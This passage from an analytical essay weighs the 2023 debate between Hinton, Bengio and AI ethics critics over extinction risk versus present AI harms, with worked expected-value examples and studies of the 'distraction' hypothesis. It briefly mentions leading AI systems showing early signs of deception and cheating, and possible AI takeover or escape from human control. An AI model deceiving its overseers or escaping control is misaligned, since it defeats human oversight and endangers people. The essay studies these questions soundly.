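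Hinton's dislike of military funding seems to go back decades. Bengio told the Financial Times that it was one of the reasons Hinton gave for leaving Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in 1987, when much of his funding came from the US military. In 2018 Hinton gave a different reason, that he approved of Canada's higher taxes, though he may well have had both reasons.

### What the two men were saying in 2018

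Martin Ford (2018) interviewed both men for *Architects of Intelligence* between February and August 2018, the year *Gender Shades* came out. He asked them many of the same questions, so readers can compare fairly directly what each worried about five years before changing his mind.

| Subject | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that kill without a human decision | The world should treat them like chemical weapons | Had campaigned against them |
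| Manipulating voters | Cambridge Analytica "did a lot of damage" | Dangerous for democracy |
| Lost jobs | Basic income is sensible; the trouble lies in the social system | Basic income could work; run pilot experiments |
| Biased data | Did not bring it up when asked about risks | Could reinforce discrimination; act now |
| Regulation | "Lots", but he was no expert | Needed everywhere; he did not trust companies to do it themselves |
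| Superintelligent AI | Nuclear war and an engineered virus were much bigger threats | "Science fiction" |

Hinton did care about present harms. He spoke about weapons, elections and inequality in an interview while he still worked for Google, so Mitchell's complaint that he didn't speak out is too broad. He criticised Vladimir Putin, societies that let the richest 1% take all the gains, and the founder of Cambridge Analytica (the firm that used Facebook data to target voters), but he did not criticise Google.

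Bias is the clearest omission from Hinton's answers to Ford. When Ford asked about risks beyond weapons, such as privacy and transparency, Hinton immediately turned to elections. He said he didn't have much to offer on regulation.

Many critics of AI in medicine and government wanted systems that could give reasons for their decisions, which neural networks generally can't do. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton used a handwritten number to show that people can't always do this either, since they recognise a digit without being able to say how. In a February 2020 tweet, quoted in Blunt's *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, he asked readers to suppose they had cancer and had to choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. He then asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

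Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society, replied that she wanted to talk about the other 10%. She raised the possibility that the AI surgeon had learned from data that oversampled white men, and so did consistently worse for everyone else.

Suppose, for example, that the AI surgeon has a 95% cure rate for four-fifths of patients and a 70% cure rate for the remaining fifth. Its overall rate is then 90%, as in Hinton's question. If the human surgeon cures 80% of every group, the AI is better for most patients but worse for that fifth. A patient who knows only the average can't tell which surgeon is better for them. Buolamwini and Gebru had shown the same problem in real products two years before Hinton's question.

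Crawford's reply doesn't refute Hinton's argument that being unable to explain a system's decisions is no reason to ban it if it works. That argument could still be right if regulators also required results for each group of patients. But Hinton's question assumed that one number was enough, which is roughly what *Gender Shades* had shown to be false. The question is the nearest thing to a dismissal in his record on bias before 2023, but it is better described as an oversight by someone who "worked on other things".

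Still, the verdict is uncomfortable for a scientist of his standing. He had helped invent the method, which was already in commercial products, and a former student of the subject could have read the abstract of *Gender Shades* in a minute.

The word "late" can also mislead when critics apply it to Hinton's fear of superintelligence. The Irish Times reports that he had long believed the existential risk was far off, and only recently changed his mind about its urgency. In 2018 he told Ford that an AI able to hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person would probably arrive in 10 to 100 years. He thought people should worry about nuclear war and about a disgruntled graduate student making a lethal virus, "not ultra-intelligent systems". So he had already considered the danger, but he gave it low priority until 2023.

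### Bengio had dismissed a different warning

Some of Bengio's answers to Ford in 2018 resemble what his critics later said. He said that biased data could reinforce discrimination and that governments and companies could act on it immediately. He thought it was "crazy" and wrong to let machines decide things like whether a person should go back to prison, because they don't understand the human context. Ford objected that human judges are hardly reliable and that a well-programmed security robot might at least not be racist. Bengio said he would rather have an imperfect human judge than a machine that doesn't know what it is doing.

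He also worried about surveillance. He said that with the science of 2018, a government could build a system to recognise and track faces and have a "Big Brother society" within a few years, and that this could happen in democracies sliding towards autocracy as well as in China. He objected to companies using AI to target advertising, partly because it helps large firms keep smaller ones out of their markets. This objection is close to the critics' complaint about concentrated corporate power.

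Bengio had also acted on these concerns. He had signed a letter to KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be heading towards research on autonomous weapons, and said the university had since promised to avoid military systems without a human in the loop. He had also spoken to a meeting of G7 ministers about how to develop AI while keeping the public's trust. These actions, along with his part in the Montreal Declaration, make it hard to argue that he ignored the harms that concern AI ethics.

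Bengio did dismiss existential risk. When Ford asked him about the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, Bengio replied that he was not concerned. He said such scenarios were not compatible with how people built AI, though things might be different in a few decades, and that it was fine for some people to study the question. He added that those fears were perhaps "detracting from some of the most pressing issues that we could act on now".

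Before he changed his mind, Bengio had made the distraction argument himself, five years before Whittaker and others used it against Hinton. He was probably thinking partly of this when he admitted to "motivated reasoning" in October 2026.

The complaint about missing solidarity is harder to apply to Bengio, who didn't work at Google. Outsiders could still speak up, as Chowdhury and the 4,300 outside signatories of the petition did, so it would be fair to ask what he did at the time. But a charge against him would need evidence separate from Hinton's silence.

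Yoshua Bengio is sometimes confused here with Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager at Google. In her December 2020 interview, Gebru spoke warmly of Samy, who had protected her team and was "horrified" by how Google treated her. Neither his support for her nor Hinton's silence is evidence about Yoshua.

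## Are present harms less serious than the risk of extinction?

On 2 May 2023, Jake Tapper asked Hinton on CNN whether he wished he had supported Gebru and other whistleblowers more. In his answer, Hinton said their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as a machine takeover, although Tapper had not asked him to rank them.

His later remarks in the interview suggest what he meant by the word. He thought it would be very hard to get countries to agree on rules about manipulating voters or using robots in war. But he said an AI takeover would hurt everybody, so "we're all in the same boat", and China and the United States might reach an agreement as they could over nuclear war.

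Hinton's critics replied that AI's present harms do not affect everyone equally. Whittaker told Fast Company that it was "stunning" for someone to say that current harms, which Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers feel most, aren't existential. She treated Hinton's comparison as a flat denial that these harms are existential, but her main point was that they do not reach somebody with his money, which is what she meant by "Those aren't existential to me".

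On 8 May, Gebru and other women and non-binary technology experts published Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). They described themselves as part of the "global majority", a term for the people of colour who make up most of the world's population, and rejected the premise that "only wealthy white men get to decide what constitutes an existential threat". They wrote that the risk is already existential for refugees who lose the right to asylum because of racism in border management and for people who lose vital financial services because of biased software. They asked journalists and policymakers to consult the communities that technology harms most.

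Chowdhury said in August that wealth, race or gender shields people who fear AI catastrophe from structural inequality. This is partly a point about exposure. A rich professor may face only the danger of an AI takeover, while a refugee faces both inequality and a takeover, which would kill refugees too. The professor can therefore easily overlook inequality, but this doesn't show that he has misjudged the risk of a takeover.

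Rolling Stone India asked Hinton that month whether he stood by what he had told CNN. He called for urgent action on bias and discrimination, but still considered it a graver danger that digital intelligence might replace people as "the apex intelligence". He had dropped the word "existentially" and now spoke of a threat "to humanity", which made clear that he meant the danger to the species as a whole.

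### The dispute over the word

The disagreement is partly about what "existential" means and partly about which harm is worse. People could agree on the meaning and still disagree about which harm is worse.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in using "existential risk" for outcomes that would wipe out humanity or cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive. Nick Bostrom's definition is broader, since it covers all intelligent life that began on Earth. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, limits the term to extinction because most of the public argument is about extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

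Swoboda and colleagues also found that both sides use terms loosely. In *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without clearly separating them. In an article on catastrophic AI risk, Bengio seems to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

The signatories of the May letter used the word "existential" for threats to a person's life and safety, or to a community's standing. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech given in London that November, Vice President Kamala Harris (2023) used it for threats both to humanity and to individuals. She said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger the existence of humanity, and demanded global action. She then asked of an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, "is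 that not existential for him?"

The definitions also differ on whether the damage must be permanent. Rolling Stone India tells of Mellow, a pseudonym for an older Black woman in Los Angeles whom a scoring system judged ineligible for housing. She appealed several times without success, then cornered a city official at a public event, and the official approved a review that got her a place. Homelessness threatened her existence in the letter's sense, but she recovered, partly through luck and persistence. A refugee whom a government sends back to be killed does not recover, and neither would humanity after extinction.

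Defining "existential" can't settle which harms are more serious. If the word refers to the whole species, a wrong asylum decision is almost by definition less existential than an AI takeover, but that is little evidence of how much the decision matters. If it refers to a person's life, a wrong decision is clearly existential for the refugee, but it doesn't follow that harm to one group is as great as the death of everyone.

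### A worked example

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people in the next 20 years, and that AI systems are certain to cause harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths in each of those years. These numbers are made up, and people can disagree about how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one death.

With a 1% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 1% of 8 billion lives, or 80 million. Present harms are equivalent to the loss of 2 million lives over the 20 years, so the expected loss from extinction is 40 times greater. The two would be equal if the chance of extinction were 1 in 4,000.

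The result therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure directly. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he published in June 2023, suggested breaking it into four estimates:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, somebody will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal.
- C: if so, somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals people did not intend.
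- D: even then, existing defences will protect us.

All four assume that governments make no relevant change to regulation. The risk of catastrophe is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. If A is 50%, B and C are 10% each and D is 90%, the result is just under 1%. Lowering D to 50% gives almost 5%, and raising it to 99% gives about 0.1%, so two people who disagree only about how well our defences would work can differ by a factor of 50. Bengio's formula also covers catastrophes short of extinction, so the figures for extinction alone should be lower. The calculation doesn't show how much evidence supports any of these estimates.

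According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), doubts about extinction from AI would make it relatively more attractive to work on present AI harms, and also on poverty, global health and climate change.

Where to spend money depends on tractability, meaning how much extra effort would achieve, as well as on which harm is worse. Suppose a government could spend a billion dollars on present harms and reduce them by a tenth, saving the equivalent of 200,000 lives. Spending the same money on preventing extinction would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.999%, saving 80,000 lives on average. The government should then spend the money on present harms, even though the risk of extinction is 40 times worse in expected lives lost.

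Small changes in the assumptions reverse the answer:

| Assumption | Lives saved by spending on extinction | Lives saved by spending on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| The chance of extinction is 10% | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| The money cuts the 1% chance by a hundredth | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Future people count, so extinction costs 100 billion lives | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
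| The chance is 10%, but the money cuts it by only one part in 100,000 | 8,000 | 200,000 |

The two sides also disagree about how tractable each problem is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people make about AI risk, includes the view that if the danger is centuries away, action now is unlikely to help and future people will be better placed to act. This was reasonable for anyone who shared Bengio's old estimate that superhuman AI was decades to centuries away, but it is harder to hold if such AI could arrive in five years. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes doubts about whether governments and companies could carry out what AI ethics researchers recommend.

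Counting future people makes the largest difference in principle, because extinction would also prevent everyone who might otherwise have lived. Longtermists give this great weight. Others think that a person who is never born has lost nothing, so they would count only the 8 billion people alive now, which was enough to put extinction first in two rows of the table. The example also leaves out the possibility that discrimination that AI systems entrench now will continue for generations and harm future people too.

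A critic could reject adding up lives altogether, because it treats a harm to people who are already badly off as equal to one that falls on everybody. Giving the worst off extra weight, for example by counting each of their losses twice, would raise the present-harms figure to 400,000, which is still below the 800,000 in the table. A stronger objection is that wrongful arrest violates somebody's rights, and that a government must stop doing it whatever else the money could achieve. On this view the government owes the arrested person a remedy, and slightly reducing some other risk does not remove that obligation. This is probably the best argument for the critics' priorities that doesn't require extinction to be unlikely. It works best for harms that governments themselves commit, and it allows governments to prepare for a takeover as well.

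### Importance, urgency and small chances

Hinton called AI takeover the more serious problem and bias an urgent one, and the two judgements are compatible. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response on the website fast.ai to the extinction statement of 30 May, argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It adds that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

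That is a fair challenge to the executives but a weaker argument against the statement, because a distant danger is urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. Bengio thought the preparation would probably take more than five years.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied to Hinton in May that the risks were "real and here now". In late June, Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued that doomsday talk encourages nations to race to develop AI, which benefits technology companies, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Both arguments are about the effects of talking about extinction, so they don't show that extinction is any less serious. Evidence is also needed to establish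 whether the talk has these effects.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, objected to the editorial's contrast between "fearmongering narratives" and "actual risks". He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this principle when they investigate many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home a patient who is having one would be much worse.

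Price's main example is the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals on its booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure per 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggested an upper limit on the risk from a technology that could kill 8 billion people, based on commercial flying, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights. He called the comparison very crude. A 1% chance of extinction would be 100,000 times higher than that limit.

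One objection is that the principle could justify almost anything. If tiny chances count, anybody can invent a large enough catastrophe and demand that everyone else prevent it, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answered that practical decisions must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and that experts give an AI disaster a probability that is far from tiny. His answer depends on how reliable those estimates are.

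Price argues convincingly that people shouldn't dismiss the danger without showing that it is very unlikely, and the editors did not show this in the passages he quotes. He does less to show that the danger should take priority over present harms. In the starting case above, the chance of extinction is far over his limit, yet the billion dollars still does more good if spent on present harms. Price wanted researchers and governments to deal with both kinds of risk, and thought that specialising in one would be inefficient.

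### When present harms add up

Kasirzadeh offers a way to connect social risks and existential risks without changing the meaning of "existential". She cites Hinton's CNN remark as a notable example of the tendency to treat the two as separate. Most writing on existential risk describes what she calls a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or cripples humanity. She proposes an accumulative alternative, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

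The process starts with many AI systems that each damage one part of society. The damage spreads, as when job losses destabilise politics, and the separate problems make each other worse. Eventually institutions can no longer correct themselves, and a shock they would once have survived can bring them down. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

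Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust any source enough to cooperate on a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which quickly spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies and supply chains largely recovered. She also concedes that tracking so many interactions will be difficult, and calls for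 monitoring systems and simulations that do not yet exist.

Kasirzadeh's scenario supports some of the critics' concerns more than others. Surveillance, disinformation and concentrated wealth are major causes of the collapse it describes. Discrimination plays a smaller part, and she says that not all social risks have existential implications. The scenario also includes bioterrorism and attacks on infrastructure, which people in AI safety already worry about. And if wrongful arrests matter mainly because they might contribute to a collapse, Hinton's standard still applies. Gebru and her colleagues had argued that these harms are serious for the people who suffer them, whatever happens to civilisation.

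Still, the comparison can change if present harms accumulate and add to the risk of extinction. If spending the billion dollars on present harms also made society slightly more resilient, and so cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.999%, the expected number of lives saved would rise from 200,000 to 280,000.

Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates decisive from accumulative risks and counts mass unemployment, concentrated power and the erosion of shared knowledge as accumulative. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path in which AI takes over economically useful work until people can't afford to meet their basic needs. Preventing this early would be difficult because the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks, which is what customers want. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative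 AI Risks* (2026) argues that harms from repeated everyday use attract less attention than a single imaginable disaster but deserve sustained attention, just as existential risks do. These papers describe how a catastrophe could build up, but none shows that one is under way.

### Bengio's case for working on both

In his FAQ, Bengio called the worry about neglecting current harms "a very important point" and denied that people had to choose between addressing those harms and future risks. He asked whether we should "ignore future sea level rises" because climate change is already causing droughts. In an interview with Obsolete, a publication about AI, he also called the choice between AI ethics and AI safety a false one.

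The climate analogy is only partly right. Droughts and rising seas have a common cause, so cutting emissions reduces both. A biased lending program and a machine that escapes human control have less in common, and balancing the lending program's data would do little to contain the machine. Bengio thinks the two problems overlap more than they seem to, since both involve AI systems and companies whose goals don't match society's needs. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 article in TIME, Brauner and Chan similarly argued that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction.

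Bengio also answered the argument that people should heavily discount distant and uncertain harms. He agreed that uncertainty should reduce their weight, and said this was one reason he cared so much about current harms. But he thought the size of the possible loss had to count too. He distinguished "unlikely" from "uncertain", and wrote that when a danger is plausible but its details are unclear, the sensible response is to try to clarify them.

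A government that funds work on both problems still has to decide how much to spend on each. In the worked example, a second billion dollars might reduce present harms by only 2%, because the first had already paid for the easiest improvements. The second billion would then save the equivalent of 40,000 lives if spent on present harms and 80,000 if spent on preventing extinction, so the government should split the money. The right split depends on the same disputed numbers.

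Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) concluded that, for now, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their effort on more urgent risks while learning to understand the existential threat. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that early signs of deception and cheating had since appeared in leading AI systems. If he is right about what those signs mean, a larger share of effort should go to preventing an AI takeover than when Brookings gave its advice.

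## Did talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Talking about extinction could do damage even if extinction is the worse danger. Many people have asserted the distraction hypothesis, that such talk draws attention away from present harms, but few have tested it. The tests so far suggest that warnings about extinction do little to reduce ordinary people's concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The evidence on news coverage and charitable funding is thinner but mostly counts against the hypothesis too. The evidence for it is strongest for governments, particularly the British government.

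### What would count as distraction

Even if newspapers wrote a lot about extinction in 2023 and little about biased algorithms, that wouldn't show that the first caused the second. To show that, a critic would have to compare what happened with what newspapers, funders and lawmakers would have done if Hinton, Bengio and the others had kept quiet, which nobody can observe.

Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI, 20 of them about discrimination. A year later, after ChatGPT, they publish 300 a month, of which 30 are about discrimination and 60 about extinction. Discrimination's share has fallen from 20% to 10%, but the number of articles about it has risen by half. The talk of extinction drew much coverage away from discrimination if editors would otherwise have given it those 60 slots, but none if they would have filled them with product launches.

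In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) writes that if all worries about AI share a fixed amount of attention and money, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But he adds that warnings about extinction might also persuade people that AI's risks in general matter, and so attract enough attention and money for both to gain. Häggström, a mathematician who says he mostly sympathizes with the AI safety side, thought the evidence in 2024 was too preliminary to settle the question.

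Proponents describe several ways that talk of extinction could draw attention away from present harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by four researchers, starts from the fact that people and institutions have limited attention. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focused on one thing. But the essay focused mainly on the risk that concern about extinction by AI would crowd out climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and less on AI's other harms.

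In 2023 Gebru told Reimagining the Internet that legislators had been "distracted by claims of superpower impending apocalypse" and were not talking about companies, labour exploitation, data protection or what goes into the models. She added that people were discussing a new body to deal with existential risk even though agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in the US, already know how to regulate corporations.

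That October, Joy Buolamwini argued that calling hypothetical harms more important than existing ones takes money and lawmakers' time away from the harms that already exist. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, had complained in June that a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from problems they could start working on immediately.

The word "safety" may also draw attention away from present harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if the term covers only catastrophes from future systems, institutions will choose research projects and expert advisers to fit that definition, and developers can talk about safety while resisting effective rules.

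Company executives have also complained that talk of extinction is a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as well as Gebru. The executives' complaints make it harder to believe that such talk suits every AI company, though they don't refute the distraction hypothesis.

Swoboda and colleagues broke the argument into four supposed effects of talking about extinction: more hype and investment, more influence for executives who want to regulate themselves, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws about future AI. For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anybody. Investment in generative AI, for instance, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth,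 and it probably explains much of the worry about extinction as well. They concluded that the hypothesis was largely unsupported, though they accepted that talk of extinction could cause some distraction.

### The experiments on public concern

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand so that they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

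They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how significant their impact would be. Not every study used all three measures.

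| Study | Date (2024) | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US |

If extinction headlines distract people, the group that read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the difference between the two groups. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because they tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and some will look true by luck. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

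| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
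| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk. Most of their effects on concern about immediate harms were small and positive, whereas distraction would have reduced that concern. In Study 3, participants in every group also thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them than existential ones.

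One result in Study 2 roughly matches the critics' fear that a biased lending program will look minor next to the end of humanity. People who had just read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, a drop of 0.42. The adjusted P value was 0.051, which is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to treat the result as no effect.

Study 3 is the main reason to doubt the drop in Study 2. It had more participants, and each rated every statement about immediate harms, while each participant in Study 2 rated only one, chosen at random. With the better measure, the effect was slightly positive. But Study 3 recruited only Americans, so if the drop came mostly from the British half of Study 2's sample, Study 3 could not have replicated it.

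The claim in the paper's title that these narratives "do not distract" is stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more cautiously that they did not find consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which roughly matches the results.

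Reading five headlines once is also different from following the news for months. By 2024 the control group had lived through a year of warnings from Hinton and others, so if those warnings had already lowered people's concern about present harms, the experiments would not show it.

A second limit is that the experiments used ratings, and someone can rate both extinction and bias nine out of ten. Gebru and Buolamwini were mostly talking about limited resources, such as legislators' time and foundations' money. The participants were also members of the public, who don't decide what newspapers print, what foundations fund or what parliaments debate. The experiments are therefore good evidence that extinction headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias, but very little evidence about how editors, funders or ministers respond.

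An earlier experiment had a similar result. In 2023 D. Friedrich surveyed students and made AI safety more prominent for some of them. According to a summary on the site of BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, those students then gave more support to solving AI ethics problems, and students who worried more about AI safety tended to worry more about AI ethics too.

### What people searched for and found persuasive

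For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants had to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst overall.

The researchers worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they did not want to find this. They also noted that public searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the international summit of November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

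If the public barely looked up extinction, the warnings of 2023 can't have taken up much of its attention. But inequality, the theme closest to Gebru's and Buolamwini's work, also did badly in the test. Concerns about jobs and children may draw more public attention away from discrimination than concerns about extinction do.

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked at searches more closely at the end of 2023. He says he is closer to the people worried about existential risk than to those focused on present harms. He compared search interest in various subjects before and after the spring of 2023, when extinction was in the news. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much a quantity normally varies), those for "AI ethics" by 1.0 and those for Whittaker by 0.6. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

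Since ChatGPT was raising interest in everything to do with AI, he then tried to separate out the effect of extinction. His model assumes that general interest in AI drives both interest in extinction and interest in, say, algorithmic bias, and that no other hidden influence acts on both. It then estimates how much of the remaining change in one goes with change in the other. The estimates are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals:

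| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League (Buolamwini's organisation) | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to 0.37 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Grunewald found no distraction, with copyright as the one possible exception, and he thought copyright was a poor measure because most searches for it have nothing to do with AI. But the estimate for "AI ethics" is also negative, and its interval doesn't include zero. Although the effect is small, the model is weak, and the gains for algorithmic bias and the Algorithmic Justice League are at least as large, the results are slightly less one-sided than his conclusion.

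Grunewald admitted that the model was inaccurate. Interest in both subjects could have had a common cause. When Hinton gave an interview, journalists often called Bender or Whittaker for a reply, which would raise searches for both sides without showing that anyone had learned about wrongful arrests. Grunewald also found that Bender and Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during and after that spring, but some of the new followers may have wanted their views on extinction.

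### News coverage

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used AI models to classify English-language news articles from 27 countries. The articles were published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that covers the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. The researchers found 16,312 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and counted how many mentioned each kind of effect. An article could mention several.

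| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including lost jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| – discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| – privacy | 13.6% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images and child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

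Articles about discrimination were nearly twice as common as articles about existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones, 9.1% against 6.8%. The critics could still complain that environmental harm, the first subject of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, received little coverage. It appeared about a quarter as often as existential risk.

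The numbers are rough. The researchers could read only about a quarter of the articles they had found, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, so the sample leaves out much of the press that politicians read. The AI model they used to sort harms also made mistakes, and they dropped six of their twelve categories because it did badly on them. More importantly, they pooled nearly three years of articles. Their figures rule out the idea that extinction took over the news, but they could hide a decline in coverage of present harms. Discrimination, for example, could have had 16% of articles in 2022 and 11% in 2024 and still averaged 13%.

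*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six countries over the same period but uses different categories. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 20.2% of American articles about AI's harms and 21.2% of British ones. Failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes both dangerous capabilities and ordinary malfunctions, came up in 20.0% of the American articles, and economic and environmental harms came up in 37.3%.

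The critics' themes were also unusually common in North America, where the dispute was loudest. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used AI models to extract the moral of nearly 9,000 news stories about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The words that most distinguished the North American stories included "exploitation", "greed", "bias", "risk" and "skepticism". Much of this negativity was not specific to AI, since North American newspapers were even more negative in a comparison set of articles on other subjects. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for this, the regional gap in how often stories carried a cautionary moral shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

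So present harms had a substantial share of coverage. Critics could reply that it should have been larger, but reporters' focus on industry could also explain why it wasn't. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study which found that nearly 60% of British news articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that a third of the sources came from industry. The study came out five years before Hinton left Google, when hardly any reporters were writing about extinction, so talk of extinction is unlikely to explain any neglect of biased algorithms at that time.

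The total amount of attention paid to AI isn't fixed. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, found that AI coverage surged in 2025 and made up about 10% of all stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. This fits the Noema essay's worry better than Gebru's, since AI may well be crowding out climate change. But most stories about AI are not about extinction, and Simon's figures do not show how much coverage climate change would have received without the surge in AI stories.

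The strong version of the hypothesis looks false for news coverage, but a weaker version remains open. Testing the weaker version would require counting the articles about discrimination in each week of spring 2023 and comparing weeks with and without a major extinction story.

### Money

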